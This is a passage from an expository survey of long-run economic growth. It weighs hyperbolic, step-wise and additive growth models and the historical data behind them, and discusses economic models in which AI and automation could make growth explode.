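From 1500 onwards the growth rate rises in every row. Before that it rises, falls by almost two-thirds in the first millennium AD, and only partly recovers. Kremer argued that wars and epidemics average out over long periods, and compared growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 with 0.073 percent from then until 1600. But the first average is low largely because the population supposedly grew only from 4 million to 5 million during five thousand of those years.

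David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the hyperbolic idea to gross world product and added chance to it. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of *Y* = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *Y* is gross world product. The exponent *B* measures how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate, and corresponds to *k* in the hyperbolic rule. The constant *s* reflects how much of its output the economy reinvests, and *δ* is a steady upward or downward drift, such as the wearing out of what earlier generations built. The shocks accumulate. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories, and each has its own date for infinity or never reaches it.

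In the version Roodman mildly preferred, which starts in 10,000 BC, the estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures reached infinity by 2047. Other choices of data moved that median date to 2041 or 2060. Under the equation, the probability that growth would never run away was about 10⁻⁶⁹, but this shouldn't count as anyone's confidence about the real world.

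Roodman acknowledged that world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted from earlier data, and that since 1960 it has been lower than predicted by a growing margin. The recent gap can be estimated from the formula for the time left before infinity, *T* = 1/(*kg*). Ignoring the shocks, a *B* of 0.55 for *k* and a wait of 28 years from 2019 require the world economy to have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year. By Roodman's figures, it had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7 percent a year. The predicted date of 2047 therefore depends on growth returning quickly to the model's path.

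Other versions of the exercise did worse. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person instead of total output, the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BC. When he started the output series a million years ago, he found a 98 percent chance that humanity's economy would never take off.

Roodman also thought infinite output was physically impossible, and named several things the model omits. Real investment takes time, people change what they save and consume as conditions change, and production uses up energy and natural resources. When he let growth damage the stock of resources in one simulation, output climbed steeply, as before, and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the infinities are best read as a sign of instability, which could end in a boom or a disaster.

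### A few steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods that each have their own typical doubling time. He took DeLong's series for world output, replaced the oldest figures with estimates reaching back two million years, and looked for a few exponential curves that together would reproduce the combined data.

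His simpler version adds the curves. A slow curve that starts high makes up most of the total at first, and a faster one that starts very low eventually overtakes it. The version he preferred blends two curves *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), which is ordinary addition when *a* = 1. A larger *a* makes the switch from one mode to the next more abrupt, as when farming and hunting compete for the same land, and a smaller *a* makes it more gradual, as when farming and industry help each other.

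| Growth mode | Doubling time when added | Doubling time when blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions of Hanson's model had an average error under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The hyperbola does fit the farming era badly, but Hanson's versions would be expected to fit more closely anyway, because they have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three.

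In the blended version, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also included the earlier growth of animal brains, which gave a third ratio of about 150. If the next mode were faster than industry by one of these factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of anyone noticing the change, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

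Hanson's argument for when the next growth mode would arrive is weaker. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates such as 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson found the timing estimates less reliable than the growth rates, and in another abstract of the paper he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

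Even the predicted growth rate depends on a very small sample. An undated essay, Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, accepts Hanson's history but measures the present economy by its actual doubling time of about 15 years. By that measure, growth became 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If the speedup shrinks to about a quarter of its size each time, the next one is 15-fold, and the economy would double every year. The essay's rule is no better supported than Hanson's, since two numbers are compatible with a constant factor, a shrinking one or no rule at all. But the forecasts are very far apart, because weekly doubling would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, and yearly doubling by two.

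Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900 and calculated how much output would grow by 2000, a test that most people who fit long curves leave out. Adding the curves gave a factor of 35, very close to the actual 37. The blended version, which produced the two-week estimate, gave 22.

We can also test both versions against growth since then. In the blended version, the industrial mode catches up with the older one in 2020, when growth should be about 5.5 percent a year, halfway between almost nothing and 11 percent. The simpler version implies 4.7 percent. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was lower than both, at about 3.7 percent.

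Hanson observes that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, long before it is large enough to affect the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. This observation is useful whether or not the curves are reliable. Someone trying to find the next mode could look for small activities growing far faster than the economy, though Hanson warns that nearly all of these slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

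### How much of the early record is guesswork

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman disagree about the growth curve, but their numbers for most of the period since 10,000 BC derive from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by McEvedy and Jones (1978). Where their results about the ancient world agree, they therefore do not independently confirm each other.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tried to find out where such numbers come from. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman used a published scale of uncertainty that puts the population figures within 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. He found that raising or lowering the whole series along that scale moved his median date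 by only a few years. But that check assumes that the early figures are all too high or all too low, while measured acceleration depends on how their errors differ from each other.

Garfinkel also examined archaeological evidence that economists had not used, including counts of radiocarbon dates, a rough guide to a region's population. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a much older acceleration. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. His main finding, though, was that little is known about growth before modern times.

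In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano largely accepted the criticism of the data. He noted that the apparent acceleration between the period before AD 1 and the fifteen centuries after it would disappear if the population estimate for AD 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5. If Kremer's figure for AD 1 is raised from 170 million people to 255 million, growth comes to 0.042 percent a year before that date and 0.047 percent from then until 1600, which is almost no acceleration.

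Christiano thought that removing bad data leaves people with whatever they believed beforehand, and so does not favour a single break. He considered a smooth but noisy acceleration the simpler starting assumption because it has fewer constants to adjust. He also pointed out that the data after 1500, the best available, show growth rising over several centuries and fit badly with a sudden switch from one exponential to another.

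Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over a few centuries would look much like that. One-off events also complicate the period. Maize and potatoes, which reached Europe and Asia from the Americas, may account for much of the rise in population. He thought that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Human evolution may have supported growth in foraging societies, whereas farming societies cleared land and bred better crops, and industrial ones could use fossil fuels and organised research. He found it hard to believe that one equation with fixed constants described all of this.

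Christiano objected that if many separate factors raised growth and each changed at its own time, their combined effect would be gradual. A sudden break would require them to have changed together, and that would need explaining. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, even if historians have no satisfying explanation. As a partial explanation, he mentioned the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that trade raised wages in England, coal was cheap there, and the combination made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

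Garfinkel defined the hypothesis he rejected as growth rates rising in proportion to the size of the economy, which means *k* = 1. Roodman also objected, in a separate reply, that the question in Garfinkel's title depends on whether *k* is above zero. With any positive *k*, the size of the economy reaches infinity on a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Rejecting Kremer's exact rule of *k* = 1 therefore does not show that growth was steady.

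Garfinkel's own estimate of *k*, based on population figures up to 1700, was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes 1, but it includes both exponential growth and values such as 0.3, at which growth still runs away. So Roodman was right about the logic of the test. But Garfinkel's complaint about the quality of the data applies to every value of *k*. An estimate of 0.55 does not resolve that problem, because it relies on guessed ancient figures as well as the well-recorded surge after 1700.

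### The slowdown since 1960

Economic growth stopped accelerating during the period with the best data. In his essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander plotted the doubling time of the world economy against the date. He found that for most of recorded history the points fell close to a line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but that doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960.

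His chart counts years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the older pattern look tidier than it is. A different end date would change the line. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* avoids this problem by comparing growth rates with the size of the economy, and in DeLong's data the two still rise roughly together.

Alexander attributes the break to falling birth rates, which ended the feedback loop Kremer had described between population and technology. This explanation has the considerable merit of accounting for both the long acceleration and its end with one mechanism. It also implies that acceleration could resume if output led to new ideas by some route other than more births, a possibility economists have examined with models of automated research.

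World economic growth has slowed since the 1960s, from an average of more than 5 percent a year in that decade to about 3 percent in the 2010s, as calculated by the philosopher Magnus Vinding. He used the decline to argue against an AI-driven explosion in growth. Computers have far exceeded people at some mental tasks for decades, and science and industry depend on them more each year. If human thinking were the main limit on growth, he reasoned, growth should have been rising. Since it fell, other limits, such as energy supply and manufacturing capacity, probably matter too.

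Vinding called this weak evidence, and slower population growth weakens it further. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and by little more than 1 percent in the 2010s, which accounts for roughly half of the fall. Part of the rest may reflect the end of rapid recovery and catch-up growth in countries such as Japan. Software that multiplies huge numbers also leaves most research to people, so its record is little guide to the effects of software that could do all of it. His figures end in 2021, so they cannot show any effect from more recent AI. They are still strong evidence against the narrower claim that world output was still growing hyperbolically.

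Among long-run series, income per person in the United States has grown the most steadily. Economists often say it has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Roodman gives an average of 1.7 percent since 1820, which doubles income about every 41 years. Steam power, electricity and computers all arrived during that time, but none of them lastingly changed the growth rate. Anyone who expects a new technology to raise growth permanently has to explain why these did not.

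The steady rate is hard to explain. Roodman notes that standard models yield constant growth only because economists build it in, usually by assuming that technology or population grows at a constant rate. If American income growth depended on a steadily expanding supply of people, it should have slowed as population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. This doesn't refute Kremer, because the country can use ideas from elsewhere, but it leaves no simple reason to expect 2 percent growth to continue indefinitely.

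Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not account for, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared exponential and additive growth across countries and periods and again found strong evidence for additive growth. Over the more distant past, the yearly addition in Philippon's model stays constant for a period and then changes. This pattern resembles Hanson's steps, except that percentage growth slows between the changes.

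### A singularity in the past

Some writers hold that if history contains a singularity, it has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post that the Industrial Revolution was the singularity and that it was over by the end of the First World War. It transformed how people lived, worked and thought, and nobody could have predicted the result. He used the word to mean a sudden jump and an unforeseeable future, not growth that reaches infinity.

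The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, also puts the period of greatest change behind us, though he doesn't call industrialisation a singularity. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. He attributed the steep rise in output since 1750 to capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth, and warned against treating new markets and a finer division of labour as technological progress.

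Lists of inventions depend heavily on who compiles them, and readers of Nordmann's article soon produced long lists of their own for the years after 1957. The fall in child mortality is better evidence, because it is a measurement and can happen only once on that scale. Nordmann's comparison between generations also dates from 2008, so it leaves out everything since. His point about output is sounder, because nobody can tell from a chart of world production alone whether inventions, trade or institutions made it rise.

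Statistics alone cannot establish when the break came. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) looked for the level above which yearly figures for world output best fit a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values make up most of the total. That level was the figure for 1700, about half a century before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko's population curves changed in about the same year. But Naudé's procedure always selects some level, so it would produce a date even if growth had accelerated smoothly.

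*Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (Ron Nielsen, 2017) goes to the opposite extreme. It argues that the Industrial Revolution left no mark on the growth curve even in Britain, because a hyperbola rises slowly for a long time and then quickly while following the same rule throughout. A hyperbola can create the illusion of a takeoff, but Kremer's tests were less clear-cut than Nielsen's conclusion. Kremer found no break at 1800 in the full population series, but he could find one when he left out the figures after 1960. If the choice of end date determines whether the Industrial Revolution is visible, the series is too short and rough to be strong evidence.

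### What the record can decide

Growth has not been constant over the long run. If the world economy had always grown at today's rates, it would have been impossibly small a few thousand years ago, so the full historical record does not support a forecast of steady growth forever. A forecast of infinite output by the 2040s gets no support from the past sixty years. People who make these two forecasts disagree mostly about which period to extrapolate from.

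Replacing a smooth acceleration with steps changes the forecast less than one might expect. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers the smooth version a reasonable but uncertain fit. Even if it is wrong, he writes, Hanson's growth modes would still suggest that growth could accelerate dramatically this century, although there is no strong reason to expect a new mode to follow the pattern of the old ones. Christiano reached a similar position in his exchange with Garfinkel. From historical extrapolation, he concluded "maybe, maybe not" about a coming acceleration, and he looked to technology for a more definite answer.

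A single break gives less support to such forecasts, since one transition does not form a pattern, but a second could still happen. In 1700 there was no record of lasting growth at 2 percent a year per person, so a forecaster who relied on past growth would have wrongly ruled it out. Novelty alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss faster growth. But this example doesn't show how likely faster growth is, and history offers at most two transitions from which to estimate that.

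We can learn more from the record about causes. In every account that explains the old acceleration, growth produced something that led to more growth, and for most of history that was people. Kremer's feedback loop weakened when prosperity stopped leading to larger families. We cannot tell from population figures whether machines could replace additional people in that loop, or how much faster output would grow if they did.

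## When automation makes growth explode in economic models

Economists have modeled what could happen if machines took the place of additional people in Kremer's loop between population and technology. In these models, a singularity is runaway growth. Some economists take that to mean a literal infinity, while others mean growth above a chosen rate, such as 20 or 30 percent a year.

Most of these models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and steady growth under others. The outcome depends mainly on how fast good ideas run out and how much the economy relies on tasks that machines can't do.

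### The loop without people

New ideas let an economy produce more from the same workers and machines. Some of the extra output pays for research, which yields further ideas. This feedback loop is weak while only people can do research, because money can move people into research but cannot quickly increase the population. If machines can do the research, extra output can buy more machine researchers, which produce more ideas.

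Economists often write the production of ideas as

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *R* is the amount of research effort. Suppose machines do all the research and the economy always spends the same fraction of its output on them. If output rises in proportion to technology, research effort does too, and *A* can take the place of *R*:

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(*φ*+*λ*)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how much it gains per year.
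- *θ* sets the overall pace. If *A* starts at 1, *θ* is the growth rate at the start.
- *λ* is the return to research effort. At 1, twice the effort yields twice the ideas. Below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *φ* is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ones have gone.

The shape of the curve depends only on the sum *φ*+*λ*. The three cases below all start with *A* = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year (*θ* = 0.02). Each cell gives the level of technology, with its growth rate in brackets.

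| Year | *φ*+*λ* = 1.5 | *φ*+*λ* = 1 | *φ*+*λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 4 (4%) | 2.7 (2%) | 2.3 (1.3%) |
| 90 | 100 (20%) | 6.0 (2%) | 3.6 (1.1%) |
| 100 | infinite | 7.4 (2%) | 4 (1%) |

The first case follows the earlier hyperbolic rule, with *k* = *φ* + *λ* − 1 = 0.5, so the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. In the second, growth stays at 2 percent forever. In the third, growth slows even though machines do all the research, because each round of ideas produces a smaller proportional gain than the last.

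Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applies the same equation to machine intelligence. In his example, human engineers close a hundredfold gap between machines and people in ten years. The machines then take over the engineering, and their intelligence becomes infinite about two years and two months later. This short interval results from the example's assumed exponent of 2. He also describes a case between the table's first two columns: if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth keeps accelerating but intelligence remains finite at every date.

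### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on the exponent is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose while results per researcher fell sharply. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

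In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford take *λ* = 1 and *φ* = −2 from that study for the economy as a whole. They use these values in a larger model, but the values also work in the simple equation. Their sum is −1, well below the value in the third column of the table. In the simple equation, growth that starts at 2 percent falls to 0.4 percent after a century, even though machines do all the research.

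With these values, each doubling of research effort supports only about a third of a doubling in technology. The bare research loop would need a full doubling of technology from each doubling of effort to keep going at a constant rate.

So why does anyone expect an explosion? Because the simple equation leaves out a second loop, in which machines build more machines. An economy that gets better ideas also accumulates more capital, and so its research budget rises by more than its technology does. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as *Y* = *AK*^*β*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including those that do the work of people. In the notation used here, growth is hyperbolic when

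*λ*/(1 − *φ*) + *β* > 1

The first term is the "third of a doubling", which they put at 0.32. The second, *β*, measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. While people still do most of the work, doubling the machines alone raises output by much less than double. At a *β* of about a third, the sum is roughly 0.65 and growth does not explode. If machines can replace workers everywhere, doubling the machines amounts to building a second copy of the economy, and *β* is close to 1. The sum then easily passes the threshold, since by this estimate any *β* above 0.68 is enough.

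In a review of many models, the economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Good's account of an intelligence explosion has the opposite emphasis, attributing the explosion entirely to the design of better machines and leaving out the factories needed to build them.

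Partial automation may be enough to make growth explode. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) included two kinds of feedback. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation didn't prevent this, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

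### Weak links

Most economists hesitate over that proviso. A weak link is a task that nobody can yet automate and that limits output however productive the other tasks become. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when one becomes cheaper. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using about 5 percent more of it per hour worked, the elasticity is 0.5 and computing's share of costs falls. If the elasticity is above 1, the cheaper input's share of costs grows.

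The same number can describe how tasks combine. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally important tasks, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*y*, where *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. If every *y* is 1, output is 1. If *y* rises tenfold for half of the tasks, output rises to only 1.8. If *y* is infinite for half of the tasks, output is 2, and if it is infinite for nine tenths of them, output is 10.

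These ceilings assume that the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed. If the workers from the automated half moved to the remaining half and were equally productive there, output would quadruple, and with nine tenths automated it would rise a hundredfold. The limit is still finite, but it is much higher than in the usual illustration.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) brought this reasoning into the debate about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old and began with a puzzle. In a simple older model, income per person grows at *g*/(1 − *α*), where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *α* is the share of income that goes to capital owners. Automation raises *α*. If *g* is 1 percent, a rise in *α* from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. Two centuries of automation should therefore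 have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly constant over most of the twentieth century.

Their answer draws on the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture shrank this way as food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Automating new tasks raises capital's share of the economy, while the falling cost of tasks already automated lowers it. The two effects can cancel, so that growth stays constant even when machines do nearly everything. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues showed that the same constraint can prevent an explosion when AI automates research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast while people still have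 to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti put numbers on the effect. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so with *σ* at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to output. For cognitive work as a whole they assume a third of the economy. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, infinite productivity there raises output by less than a fifth.

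If everyone whose desk job disappeared could do the remaining human work as well as those already doing it, labour in those tasks would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is still modest, given that a third of the economy has become infinitely productive. The choice of *σ* matters more than this extra labour. The original calculation gives a factor of 3.4 when *σ* is 0.75 and infinity when *σ* is 1.

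Jones and Tonetti cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution is low. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else. They also cite a large literature in which estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below 1.

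But these estimates come from an economy in which many tasks needed people. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, a machine that can do a given task is a perfect substitute for the worker who does it, but one task is hard to substitute for another. Growiec and Prettner (2026) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once machines can do every essential task, people and machines change from complements to substitutes. Capital can then sustain growth by itself, perhaps at the 20 to 30 percent a year at which computing capacity has historically grown. Low elasticities in past data are therefore good evidence about an economy with weak links but provide little evidence about one without them.

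### A slow explosion

To work out how long it would take to get rid of the weak links, Jones and Tonetti first looked at the past. They estimated that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

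A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because productivity at that task then grows as fast as the machines improve. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023.

The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti measure automated tasks, a step they themselves call heroic. They asked an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

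To simulate the future, they assumed that ideas improve both machines and people, and that research is funded out of output. Besides *λ* = 1, *φ* = −2 and *σ* = 0.3, they assumed that the population grows by 1 percent a year, that a fifth of output goes into new capital and that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. They ran the model with machines improving at the rate they have across private business, and again with machines everywhere improving at the rate they have in the computer industry.

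| | Private business speed | Computer industry speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosion after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | growth ends up near 0.5% | growth ends up near 0.5% |

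At the slower speed, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The futures with and without permanent weak links look the same for about 75 years, so someone living through that period could not tell from the growth rate which one lay ahead.

The results follow from a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how much a gain in ideas multiplies itself through output, investment and further research. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1, just as it did when *φ*+*λ* was above 1 in the simple equation. Because ideas have become so hard to find, Φ passes 1 only if a 1 percent gain in ideas raises output by more than 3 percent. Φ is 0.95 at private business speed and 2.06 at computer speed.

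When Φ is 0.95, the economy doesn't explode unless machines take over the very last tasks, but its growth rate rises towards 19 percent a year over a very long time. That figure is highly sensitive to Φ. The formula for long-run growth is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth, so a Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent with the same population growth. A different problem with the faster scenario is that it starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the rate in the slower one, so it describes an economy in which the change has already begun.

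Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about this paper to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints on growth but many people in AI do not. The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding to a talk by Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to arrive sooner and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The model cannot settle that dispute because the pace of machine improvement is an input, taken from industries in which people did most of the research.

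### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it beforehand, and William Nordhaus of Yale looked for them in American data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017, published in a journal in 2021) defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In its model, output requires labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, ever-cheaper information capital takes over production, and growth accelerates without limit.

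He simulated a case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant supply of labour and capital that became 10 percent more productive each year. Little seemed to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth rose explosively. It passed 20 percent when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. Wages also soared, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

Nordhaus first tested the demand side by checking whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. Across 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, the opposite was slightly more common, and the shift in spending slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A group of communication and information services did gain share as it got cheaper. Even if the overall pattern had clearly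 favored such goods, the result would only have been faster growth, because unlimited acceleration in his model has to come from the supply side, for which he had six tests.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a decline to 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
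| A rising share of income for capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80% around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960, levelling off recently | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, especially in intellectual property | Positive, reaching 80% in more than a century |
| Hidden growth that official statistics miss | No broad speed-up outside the information industries up to 2014 | Negative |

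The last test was whether measured productivity jumped in the industries that use computers. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, those industries would seem to be producing more from the same inputs. Their measured productivity did not jump, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

As a reading of the data up to about 2015, that conclusion holds up well. The dates in the two positive tests are less reliable, because Nordhaus extended recent trends steadily, while under the theory he was testing, change will accelerate. The test results also depend on his model having only two inputs. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, in which automation approaches but never reaches every task, growth accelerates for generations while capital's share stays at around 36 or 37 percent, so the third test would miss the acceleration. Nordhaus also could not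 tell the elasticity of substitution from 1, whereas Jones and Tonetti conclude from the literature that it is clearly below 1. This difference shows how poorly economists know the most important number in either model.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reruns three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and hidden growth because nobody publishes regular figures for it. It also drops the capital–output test. In an economy that runs on ever-better machines, each machine would produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output should eventually fall, whereas Nordhaus had counted a rise as the warning sign.

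In July 2026 the tracker had twelve indicators, including added series such as interest rates and electricity generation. Six were neutral, including output and productivity growth, and four gave mild evidence of a transformation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. They closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus's data had passed.

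The researchers model each series on data up to 2019 and simulate where it would be now if its trend had gone flat in 2010. They count the evidence as "strong" if the actual value is above 95 percent of the simulations. A series can therefore earn the top grade by rising as it did before modern AI, and the lab says both of these series continued their historical upward trends. The lab is right that, overall, there is no decisive evidence of transformation, but one would expect the same verdict for decades in Nordhaus's simulated economy, where growth does eventually explode.

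### Whether diminishing returns stop the loop

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They count growth as explosive if world output in a year exceeds its previous maximum by 30 percent or more. Their first argument for it is based on the combined loop of ideas and machines. They give this argument weight partly because the same family of models accounts for the slowdown in economic growth since the 1960s, when population growth fell.

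The second argument is that if AI can do a worker's job, a company can add workers by buying hardware, so rapid growth doesn't require new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that reinvested 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year even if technology didn't improve.

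The calculation is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, the formula would require the economy to reinvest everything it produced. Kendiukhov collected estimates of the brain's capacity that run from about 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. But the calculation also holds hardware prices constant, and a tenfold fall in prices would cancel a tenfold underestimate of the computing needed. Software might also need far less computing than a brain does.

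Their third, more modest argument was that automating many tasks in a short time would raise output quickly, even if growth later returned to normal. They weighed these arguments against obstacles including regulation, scarce land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and customers' preference for human work. They judged that none of these ruled out explosive growth, though regulation and bottlenecks could prevent it. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

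Thorstad thinks such claims carry a heavier burden of proof, so advocates of the singularity have to do more than show that extremely fast growth is possible or consistent with the evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is diminishing returns, which he compares to fishing in a deep pond where the fish near the surface are the easiest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell. Thorstad sees no sign that machine intelligence will be an exception, and cites an eighteenfold fall in the chip industry's research productivity between 1971 and 2014.

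The chip example is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it looks. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years over the same period, it doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, compared with a third of a doubling of technology in the economy as a whole. Returns did diminish, but they stayed far above the level at which a self-improvement loop dies out. Chips might still be unable to improve themselves explosively, because chipmakers drew on money and on discoveries from other fields, and a chip with twice the density does not do twice the research. But the finding that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to refute self-improvement, which depends on how much harder they are getting and how fast research effort can grow.

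The two sides are also talking about different quantities. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will raise their own intelligence to many times the human level. He separates this from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. His demand for strong evidence is fair for intelligence explosions, since nobody has a good estimate of *φ* or *λ* for intelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument only requires machines that can do nearly all of the work people do, including making more machines, even if they aren't far cleverer than people. Diminishing returns to research matter much less in that case.

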